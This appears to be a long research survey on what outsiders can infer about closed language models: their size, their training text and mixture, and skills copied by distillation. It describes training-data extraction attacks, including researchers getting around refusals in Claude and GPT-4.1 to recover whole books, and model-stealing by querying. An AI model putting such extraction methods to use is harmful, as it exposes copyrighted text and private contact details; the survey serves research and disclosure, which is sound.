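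When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction band runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. The band is so wide because five extra points on the test double the estimated size.

For mixtures of experts, Li found that total parameters predicted the score better than active ones, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. That fits the idea that all the experts store facts, including those not used for a given token. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the active counts mostly fall between 10 and 40 billion, which leaves little variation to fit a line to (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*). In the first version of Li's paper, the typical error on a held-out model was a factor of 1.49 using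 total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

The method assumes that models have had broadly similar training and answer when they can. The second assumption often fails. With reasoning off, Li's estimates for Claude Opus are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, about 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. The later versions decline to answer far more often, and a refusal scores zero, the same as not knowing the answer. Li therefore doesn't conclude that Anthropic's models are shrinking, and treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

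### A lower bound from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only a lower bound on a model's size. Instead of obscure facts, it uses 37 texts that every developer's training data probably contains, including *Hamlet*, *Moby Dick*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The program shows the model 4 to 24 words from somewhere in a text and asks for the next word. Larger models predict more of these words correctly.

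Each model answers 123,000 such prompts. This takes a few million input tokens and usually under a million output tokens, or perhaps $20 at GPT-6 Sol's rates. Nikolić also measures accuracy on four obscure texts, so as to separate recall of a famous book from general skill at guessing words. The result is 444 accuracy figures per model. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the weighted combination of them that separates the models best, which gives each model one number, z. On 19 dense open-weight models,

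size in billions ≈ 41.18 · e^(0.62z)

with an R² of 0.95. Each predicted size was within a factor of two of the truth when Nikolić left that model out of the fit.

Nikolić halves this estimate to get a lower bound, then gets a second bound by comparing the target with each dense model. If the target does significantly better than a dense model with 111 billion parameters, for example, it probably has at least that many. The published bound is the higher of the two. On 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size, no bound exceeded the true total parameter count, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of it.

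The method assumes that all developers' training data contain the famous texts to about the same extent, and that size affects recall more than anything else about the training. Nikolić has some evidence for the first assumption. If one model recalls *Hamlet* better than *Moby Dick*, others usually do too. Across 56 models, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the famous texts was 0.906, against 0.428 for the obscure ones. The method would still underestimate the size of a model whose developer had trained it not to recite books.

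Nikolić applied this method to 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The highest bound was 433 billion parameters, for Claude Opus 4.6. The bound for Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash was 405 billion, the size of the largest dense model available for comparison. It was 111 billion for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, 12 billion for the "mini" versions of the last two, and 2 to 3 billion for the "nano" versions.

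The bounds are too loose to support Nikolić's suggestion that OpenAI may have stopped enlarging its models and improved them in other ways. Four of the open mixture-of-experts models also received a bound of exactly 111 billion parameters, and their true sizes were 397 billion, 400 billion, 424 billion and one trillion.

### How far to trust the size estimates

Essentially one method has produced three very different estimates of GPT-5.5's size. The first version of Li's paper put it at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly online. Sturb and LawrenceC then reran the analysis and found two problems. The first was that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. That version deducted points for wrong answers, and small models guess a lot, so many of their scores on the harder levels should have been negative. Removing the negatives raised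 the small models' scores and flattened the line relating score to size, so each extra point at the top corresponded to far more parameters. The second problem was that Sturb and LawrenceC judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong. Fixing both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% band from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion.

They offered 1.5 trillion parameters only to show how much the estimate depends on the scoring, not as the right answer. Li agreed, and replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. Li added that giving a single figure would not be honest given the spread, and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers and 89 of the questions, and reports bands. It puts GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion, with a band from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.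 That band may still be too narrow, because only two calibration points lie at the top of the range and the line is extrapolated beyond them.

The two methods that need only text overlap on several closed models.

| Model | Li's estimate | Li's 90% band | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion | 677 billion to 6.9 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion | 503 billion to 5.1 trillion | 433 billion |
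| GPT-5.3 | 1.1 trillion | 330 billion to 3.4 trillion | 217 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 334 billion to 3.4 trillion | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 766 billion | 240 billion to 2.5 trillion | 405 billion |

None of these pairs conflict, since a lower bound of 111 billion is compatible with a size of 2.2 trillion. The order of the models is more worrying, because Li has GPT-4.1 above Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's raw estimates, before the halving, are 122 billion for GPT-4.1 and 866 billion for Opus. At least one of the methods must be affected by something besides size. A likely candidate is willingness to guess. Li found that GPT-4.1 almost never admits ignorance on the hardest questions, whereas Claude models usually do, and the revised scoring gives points for a lucky guess but none for a refusal.

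A confirmed parameter count for one of these models would be a much better test of the size estimates, but *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* lists GPT-5.5's architecture and parameter count as undisclosed. OpenAI did confirm the widths that Carlini and colleagues measured in 2024, but width alone doesn't determine a model's size. The best available tests use open models left out of the calibration, and some of the estimates are far off. Li's revised method estimates about 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, and about 490 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion.

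Li also infers which models share weights, and here a developer's own account supports the inference. Two unrelated models rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that one model is a retrained version of the other, and Anthropic described 4.1 as a post-training update.

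### What a rival could do with the numbers

Finlayson and colleagues argued that a model's width alone is almost useless to a competitor. Its size is more useful because it affects the cost of running the model. The number of active parameters largely determines the computation per token, and the total number determines how much memory the provider needs. Nikolić thinks providers may keep size private because outsiders could use it to check what their models cost to run.

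The present estimates are poorly suited to that sort of accounting. The top of Li's range is ten times the bottom, and the range covers total parameters, while much of the running cost depends on active ones. Li also concedes that the older method of working backwards from a model's price and speed gives a narrower range, and a rival can do that with published prices and timed responses.

Knowing the size of a competitor's model would also help a rival understand why it is better. If GPT-5.5 leads because it has several times as many parameters, a rival needs more chips to catch up, but if it is no larger than other models, its advantage comes from its data or training. Determining which is true would require distinguishing 1.5 trillion parameters from 5 trillion, which nobody can yet do from outside.

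A company that wants a working design for a trillion-parameter model can download one, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, with every layer-level choice included. An inferred width and depth add little to that. An estimate that is off by 23% also isn't enough to extract weights with Zheng and colleagues' attack on a transformer block, which assumed a known architecture and needs the exact dimensions.

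## Pre-training data: fragments, membership and mixture

Companies that release a model's weights and architecture for download usually still withhold the text they trained it on. Fragments of that text come out in the model's answers all the same, and outsiders have inferred some facts about the rest. They might be after any of four things:

- passages, meaning the exact wording of particular pieces of training text
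- membership, meaning whether the developer trained on a particular document, such as a novel or a newspaper article
- the mixture, meaning the shares of English, French, computer code, books and so on
- the full corpus, together with the rules the developer used to filter it, remove duplicates and decide what to repeat

Researchers have extracted passages of training text from commercial models, including nearly the whole of a few novels. They have also estimated data mixtures, but mostly for the text used to train a model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), which may differ from the text used to train the model itself. Membership tests, which try to determine whether a document was in the training data, do little better than guessing for ordinary documents and large models. No published work has recovered a leading commercial model's full corpus or filtering rules, and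 such a model is too small to store most of its corpus.

### Passages that come out word for word

When a text such as a software licence or a famous poem appears many times in the pre-training data, the model can predict its next token efficiently by storing the exact wording.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent $200 on queries to gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, and extracted more than 10,000 different pieces of its training text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). The longest was over 4,000 characters long and came from a website's terms of service. Others included poems, code, research paper abstracts and private individuals' contact details.

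OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers needed another way to tell copying from invention. They assembled nine terabytes of public text of the kind that developers train on, and counted an output only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched something in it. This test is strict, since when they compared newer news articles with older text, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens except in quotations. It also misses a lot. Of 494 outputs that they checked by hand with a search engine, 150 were on the web, but only 70 were in the nine terabytes.

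The passages almost certainly came from pre-training. A sister model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had probably been fine-tuned differently, could complete 75% of the 1,000 longest passages when given the beginning of each. The chat model completed only 3.5% when prompted the same way, although it had previously produced all of them. Post-training had taught the chat model not to recite the text but had not removed it from the weights.

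Nasr and colleagues estimated that with a bigger budget they could extract about a gigabyte from the model. They extrapolated roughly from the behaviour of a smaller open model, and expected the true figure to be higher. A gigabyte is about 1/9,000 of the text they were searching.

Later work went after whole books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States, from four commercial models. They counted only near-verbatim runs of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

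| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim run | Cost of the main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The researchers had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in Gemini or Grok. They also recovered over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* from Claude. Even the 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words. As a control, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models had finished training, and recovered none of it.

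The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of how much each has memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but a more laborious attempt extracted more text. The figures are also not typical of books in general, because the researchers mostly picked titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less. They failed to extract one of the thirteen books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, from any of the models.

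Ahmed and colleagues concede that there are easier ways to pirate a book. Researchers need a copy of a novel to confirm that a model has recited it, so the extraction gives them no text they lacked. It does prove that the text was in the training data, which matters in copyright disputes. A competitor learns very little from it, because the text that is easiest to extract appears all over the internet and every developer has it. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that models from three providers had memorised the same parts of the same books. If a developer's data gives it an advantage, that advantage is more likely to come from rare or carefully selected material, which a model is less likely to have memorised word for word.

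### Was this document in the training data?

If a model recites a long passage, that passage was in its training data. Models never recite most of their training documents, so researchers test for membership using a weaker sign, the tendency of a model to assign slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to other text.

The usual measure is the document's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token. A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. The simplest membership test classifies every document with a loss below some cutoff as training data. This doesn't separate memorised text from text that is easy to predict, since a children's story may have a lower loss than a chemistry paper whether or not either was in the training data.

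The stronger tests therefore ask what loss to expect for this particular document. The tester trains many reference models of the same design, some with the document in their data and some without, and computes

Λ = p(loss | document in the data) ÷ p(loss | document not in the data)

where the loss is the one measured on the model under test and the two groups of reference models supply the probabilities. If Λ is well above 1, the document was probably in the data, and a value of 1 is a toss-up. Suppose the reference models that trained on an article have losses around 2.98 on it, the others have losses around 3.00, and both groups vary by about 0.05. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so Λ will be close to 1 for nearly any loss the tester observes.

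In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models to properly test whether a document was in a language model's training data. They ran the test on models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. When each model had seen its data once, and the amount of data was in the usual proportion to the model's size, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest.

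The test did better under less typical conditions. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose to 0.797 after ten passes through its training data. Long documents and those used late in training were also easier to detect.

Detecting that a document was in the training data does not mean that anyone can extract it from the model. Of the 1,000 documents that the test marked most confidently as training data for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Even with its first 50 tokens supplied, the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

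Some earlier papers reported much better detection, with AUCs of around 0.8. Many of them used text from after the model's training cutoff as unseen examples, so a test could score well just by telling new text from old. *CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids this by using models whose developers published the order of the training data. It takes a model partway through training, at a point near the end, and compares random samples of the documents from before and after that point. The model has not yet seen the later documents. Classifiers that look only at the text find no difference between the two groups, as expected. Existing membership tests have limited success on this benchmark. The paper highlights one that detected 2.5 times as many training documents as guessing would, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but this was on a model with 70 million parameters, and the advantage shrank on larger models.

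The simple cutoff test works less well as training data grows relative to model size, which makes leading models hard to test. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, fitted a formula that predicts the test's score from the size of the model and the amount of data, then checked it on models larger than those used for the fit. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters and about 19 million training samples, the formula predicted a score of 0.95 and the test achieved 0.96. With 171 million samples, the formula predicted 0.55 and the result was again within a percentage point. The formula predicts a score of 0.5, equivalent to guessing, for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which by their account includes all contemporary language models.

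Membership tests also face practical obstacles. The tester needs the probability the model gives to every token of a chosen text, and OpenAI stopped returning those probabilities for prompts in 2023. The stronger test also needs reference models comparable to the target. Hayes and colleagues used 128 of them in each experiment, and repeating a commercial model's pre-training that many times is impractical.

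Pooling evidence across documents may overcome some of the statistical weakness. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift towards testing whether a whole dataset was in the training data by adding up the faint signals from its documents. This is more useful to a newspaper with a million archived articles than to the writer of one blog post.

### The mixture, read off the tokenizer

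The tokenizer is a better source of information about the mixture. Companies have often released it, even when they keep everything else about the model secret, so that customers, who pay by the token, can estimate their bills.

Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with a sample of text split into single bytes, which for English means single letters. It counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and adds that pair to a list of merges. It repeats this with the new token in place until the vocabulary is as large as the developer wants. The published list therefore ranks pairs by how common they were in the developer's text.

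Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that this ranking limits what the text can have consisted of. Say that a tokenizer's data was a mixture of English and French, with an unknown share α of English. An outsider takes ordinary samples of the two languages and counts three pairs of letters (the numbers here are invented):

| Pair | Per 10,000 letters of English | Per 10,000 letters of French |
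|---|---|---|
| th | 200 | 50 |
| es | 100 | 200 |
| in | 160 | 60 |

The published list has "th" first, "es" second and "in" third. Since "th" came before "es", it must have been at least as common in the mixture:

200α + 50(1 − α) ≥ 100α + 200(1 − α)

This simplifies to α ≥ 0.6. Since "es" came before "in", the same reasoning gives

100α + 200(1 − α) ≥ 160α + 60(1 − α)

which simplifies to α ≤ 0.7. Two merges have already narrowed the share of English to between 60% and 70%. A real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges, and each of them had to beat every other pair available at the time, so the range becomes very small. The outsider's samples never match the developer's text exactly, and some of the inequalities will contradict one another. Hayase and colleagues let the program violate them at a cost and look for the shares that keep the total violation lowest.

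They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves. With ten languages in the mixture, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points per language. With five sources (web pages, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code), it was about 1.3 points, because the first four are all in English and share most of their vocabulary. The error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points when they took their language samples from Wikipedia but the tokenizer's data came from the wider web. The error on a commercial tokenizer is probably closer to this last figure, because nobody outside the company knows which sources to sample.

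They estimate that the text used to train GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English. For GPT-3.5, the estimate was 63% code and only 3% text in languages other than English. For GPT-4o, the share of those other languages rose to 39%, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1%. The estimate for the first two Claude generations was 58% code and 39% English. Some of the estimates match what developers had disclosed. For example, the five languages Mistral advertised for its early models were the top five in the estimates.

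These figures describe the tokenizer's training data, though, which can differ from the model's. Meta seems to have used different data for the two with LLaMA. It reported that books made up 4.5% of the model's training data and web crawls about 82%, while Hayase and colleagues estimated that the tokenizer's data was 23% books and 11% web. Their language estimates matched Meta's description well, so estimates of language shares may apply to the model better than estimates of sources do.

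Companies also reuse tokenizers in later models. OpenAI used GPT-4o's tokenizer for GPT-5, so the tokenizer's merge list cannot reflect any change the company made to its training data in between. A company can also stop publishing its tokenizer file, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.

Other methods estimate the training mixture from the model itself. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes one that uses the proportions of different kinds of text in a model's output to estimate the proportions in its training data, based on known relationships between mixture and performance. Outsiders can't check such estimates for a closed model, so *LLMSurgeon* (2026), which also tries to estimate mixtures, includes tests on small GPT-2 models whose mixtures are known, one of them 70% books.

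### Why most of the corpus isn't there

Better extraction methods might recover more passages, but a model can hold only a limited amount of text. Morris and colleagues measured this limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences contain no grammar or facts, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them, and the improvement in its predictions shows how many bits it has stored. As they increased the amount of data, the stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

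Take a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the amount that Meta used for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. How much the corpus contains depends on how predictable it is. Assume, generously to the attacker, that someone with an excellent knowledge of language and the world needs only two more bits per token to reconstruct the exact text. Then the largest share of the corpus that the model could hold is

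3.6 × 10¹² ÷ (2 × 1.5 × 10¹³) = 12%

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. No series of questions can extract text that a model does not contain.

The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain because it comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and other set-ups give different results. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both figures measure what training achieved, so a model may be able to store more. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. Even if all 16 bits of every weight in the trillion-parameter model stored training text, they would hold only about half of the corpus and leave no room for the ability to answer questions.

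The limit is an average over the whole corpus, so a model can still recite entire novels. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has about 80,000 words, or perhaps 100,000 tokens, which take up 25 kilobytes at two bits per token. A model with hundreds of gigabytes of capacity can easily store that much for a book that appeared many times in its training data. Nikolić used the same link between size and recall to set lower bounds on the sizes of closed models.

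The results are different for text that appears only once. Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text after carefully removing duplicates. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed passages from outside their training data about as often as passages from it. Their correct completions came from having learned the language rather than from memorizing the passages.

### When the weights are public

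Training data is hardest for a developer to keep secret when the model can be downloaded, because outsiders then have the weights, the architecture and every score the model computes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger of its two open models. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* notes that the card describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge.

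Most attempts to infer training data from a model's weights concern fine-tuning, where the problem is much easier. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the outsider has the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones gives the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. The outsider then takes a large collection of public documents, computes how training on each would move the original model, and picks a set that together would move it in that direction.

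In one experiment, the fine-tuned model sorted news stories into four categories. A new model trained on 1,000 Wikipedia passages chosen in this way, with labels from the fine-tuned model, reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. So the method finds a good substitute for the training data but does not recover the data itself. In a second experiment, with a Llama model, the chosen documents also worked much better than random ones, but by the researchers' own measure of similarity they were hardly any closer to the real training text (a distance of 1.329, against 1.331 for random documents).

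*WARP* (2026) also starts from a fine-tuned model and infers from its weights alone what proportion of its training data each subject area makes up. Neither method carries over easily to pre-training, which starts from random weights that developers rarely publish and uses trillions of tokens instead of a few thousand examples.

The storage limit doesn't protect fine-tuning data either, because such a dataset often takes up less than a gigabyte and a large model has plenty of room for it. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models readily repeat their post-training data, and that training a base model on that output recovers a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

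The weights of gpt-oss revealed much less about pre-training. A language model has a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* compares the lengths of these embeddings (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) across about 200,000 tokens. About 936 tokens, mostly reserved markers and unusual bytes, have very short embeddings, probably because they never occurred in training and a routine step that shrinks unused weights reduced them. The longest embeddings for English belong to very common words and to words typical of reasoning and code. Phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites have some of the longest embeddings for other scripts.

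This was useful because GPT-5, a closed model, has the same vocabulary, so the open weights could help in choosing which of the 200,000 tokens to ask it about. The analysis took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked both the open models and the GPT-5 models what each one meant, four times per token. A model receives such a phrase as a single token, without the individual characters, so it can explain the phrase only if that token appeared in its training data. GPT-5 could explain some of the tokens but not others, so its training data very probably included at least a few phrases from adult websites.

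This membership test succeeded on a commercial model, but only for phrases of a few characters, and it doesn't show where the phrases came from. The models did better on tokens with more search hits on GitHub, where some spam pages and blocklists contain such phrases. But the correlation was moderate (0.448), and a phrase with many hits on GitHub may just be common everywhere. One reader objected that an embedding's length reflects several influences, and that the explanation for the short embeddings depends on training details OpenAI has not disclosed. GPT-5's answers are better evidence because they don't depend on how one interprets the lengths.

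An outsider can infer little from this evidence about the rules OpenAI used to select its data. A filter affects the weights only through the documents it removes, so an outsider would have to show that many particular documents were missing to infer the rule. The available membership tests are too weak to do that, even with full access to the weights. The analysis of gpt-oss found something that a stricter filter would presumably have removed, but it could not reveal what filter OpenAI used, how much text that filter removed, or which of the remaining text OpenAI repeated.

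## Trained skills: how a student model learns them from answers

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher's answers and doesn't need the teacher's weights, architecture or training text. The student can still learn skills that the teacher's developer added in post-training, sometimes from as few as a thousand answers.

### The procedure and the loss

The student's owner chooses prompts that call for the skill, collects the teacher's answers, filters them and trains the student on those that remain. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, more than half of them mathematical. They sent these to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, whose interface returned a reasoning trace with each answer. Removing failed requests and badly formatted examples left 51,581. They then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which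 left 24,496, and chose most of their final 1,000 from these, favouring long traces and a wide range of subjects. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 solutions correct, but they kept the incorrect ones because they wanted the student to learn how to reason through a problem.

Filters for agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) are often stricter, because a program can check the result. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a recorded attempt only if its result passes the task's official tests.

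Training uses the same arithmetic as pre-training. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's cross-entropy loss is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, uses this formula averaged over all the examples. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the loss smaller. The prompt's own tokens don't count towards it, according to *SODA* (2026), which calls this the dominant method for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude that supply only text.

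Classic distillation uses the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary, not just the token it happened to write. At each position the loss is

loss = −Σ q(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over all tokens v, and q is the teacher's probability. A company shrinking its own model can do this, but most commercial interfaces no longer give outsiders the probabilities.

The two losses are equal on average. Suppose the teacher gives "Paris" 86.7%, "Lyon" 11.7% and "the" 1.6%, while the student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. The classic loss is 0.77 (using natural logarithms). With text alone, the loss is 0.69 if the teacher writes "Paris", 1.20 if it writes "Lyon" and 1.61 if it writes "the". Over many answers sampled at the teacher's probabilities, these also average 0.77. Withholding the probabilities therefore makes the training signal noisier, so the student needs more answers,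 but it is still learning to match the teacher's probabilities.

Krishna and colleagues got a similar result in an early experiment. When they trained their copies of BERT classifiers on only the chosen label instead of the probabilities of all the labels, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on each of three tasks. But those tasks had only two or three possible labels, so there was much less to withhold than with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

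A student trained on fixed answers practises continuing the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this problem. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that the student writes its own answers during training and receives feedback derived from the teacher's text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) got this feedback from a second network trained to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The student earned a higher reward the more its answers resembled the teacher's.

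### The teacher as grader and task writer

A strong model can also help train a weaker one without supplying answers to copy. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes users who ask a model to criticise and improve a chain of reasoning, or to grade answers and explain its criteria. Someone training a student by reinforcement learning can use such grades as the reward, so that the student learns from its own attempts and the teacher only grades them.

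DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used its own DeepSeek-V3 model in this way. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its paper on the later R1 reasoning model, the company had V3 compare each pair of answers four times, then trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. An outsider could buy similar judgements from a commercial model.

Language models can also write practice tasks. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into tasks for agents, each with a reference solution and automatic tests. They kept a task only if the reference solution passed the tests. This produced training environments without using any developer's private ones.

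### Copying fine-tuned BERT models

Krishna and colleagues' 2019 experiments showed that narrow skills could be copied cheaply. Their copy of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative cost an estimated $62 in queries and scored 91.4%, compared with the original's 93.1%. A copy of a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another cost $388 and scored 77.8%, compared with 85.8%. The most expensive copy cost $516 and answered yes-or-no questions with 72.7% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original and 62.1% for always giving the more common answer.

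These copies started from BERT, as the originals did, so the attacker did not have to teach them English. To see how much this mattered, Krishna and colleagues also trained a small network without BERT-style pre-training. It reached an F1 score of 79.5 on real questions when it learned from the victim's answers to real questions, so it was capable of the task. When it learned from answers to nonsense questions about Wikipedia passages, it reached only 58.9. With the same kind of nonsense questions, a copy that started from BERT scored 86.1, and one that started from XLNet, a stronger public model, scored 89.2. The quality of the attacker's starting model therefore mattered more than whether it matched the victim's.

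### Style without knowledge in 2023

OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's base model, so imitators had to start from a weaker one. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained GPT-2 and two LLaMA models on ChatGPT conversations and answers that were already public, so they didn't need to query OpenAI's interface. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the resulting models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

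On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, however, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, for example, a student trained on the most data also did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for plain LLaMA and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself.

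But even then, imitating ChatGPT on a narrower task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 factual questions with answers, and training on these raised the same LLaMA model's score from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT. They concluded that a company with a much stronger base model was fairly safe from imitation, while one whose advantage came from fine-tuning a widely available base model was more vulnerable.

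Their experience is a reason to be cautious about more recent results on chat. Ye and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, after on-policy distillation. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the answers, which were to ordinary chat prompts. Gudibande and colleagues had found that GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers' ratings, so a high score from a model may also partly reflect style.

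### Large gains in mathematics and code in 2025

Muennighoff and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on their 1,000 Gemini examples in 26 minutes, using 16 graphics processors. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on 800,000 samples from R1, using only the token-by-token loss above and no reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a high-school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), a broader set of competition problems (MATH-500) and doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

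| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no distillation | After 1,000 Gemini examples | Qwen 32B student after 800,000 R1 examples | DeepSeek-R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 56.6 | 62.1 | 71.5 |

Gemini scored 60.0% on AIME, so the first student closed about 70% of the gap to its teacher. The student's score rose to 56.7% when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. The first column only approximates the starting score of DeepSeek's student, because it comes from the chat version of the Qwen model.

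AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), single runs of DeepSeek's 32B student scored from 60% to 80% on the same 30 problems. The gain on MATH-500 looks smaller but is more reliable, because it represents 43 more correct answers out of 500.

On LiveCodeBench, a test of programming, DeepSeek's 32B student scored 57.2% and R1 scored 65.9%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, three times as many as GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model. It did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions (33.8% against 49.9%) and on code (16.9% against 32.9%).

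DeepSeek also tried to teach a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters to reason without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled model of the same size. Reinforcement learning has done better in other comparisons. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites one by the French company Mistral in which the distilled model led by only 60.71 to 58.91 on average. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on three sets of mathematics problems in which a 32B model trained by a newer reinforcement-learning method averaged 93.6%, ahead of DeepSeek's distilled student at 91.4%. Distillation saved a lot of work in early 2025, but a developer with a good enough training method could reach similar scores without it.

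### Why the results changed

The student models of 2025 started out much stronger. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could already solve 84% of MATH-500 before training on any of Gemini's reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason from the many examples of reasoning in its pre-training data, and that the 1,000 new examples only activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the same view of the experiment.

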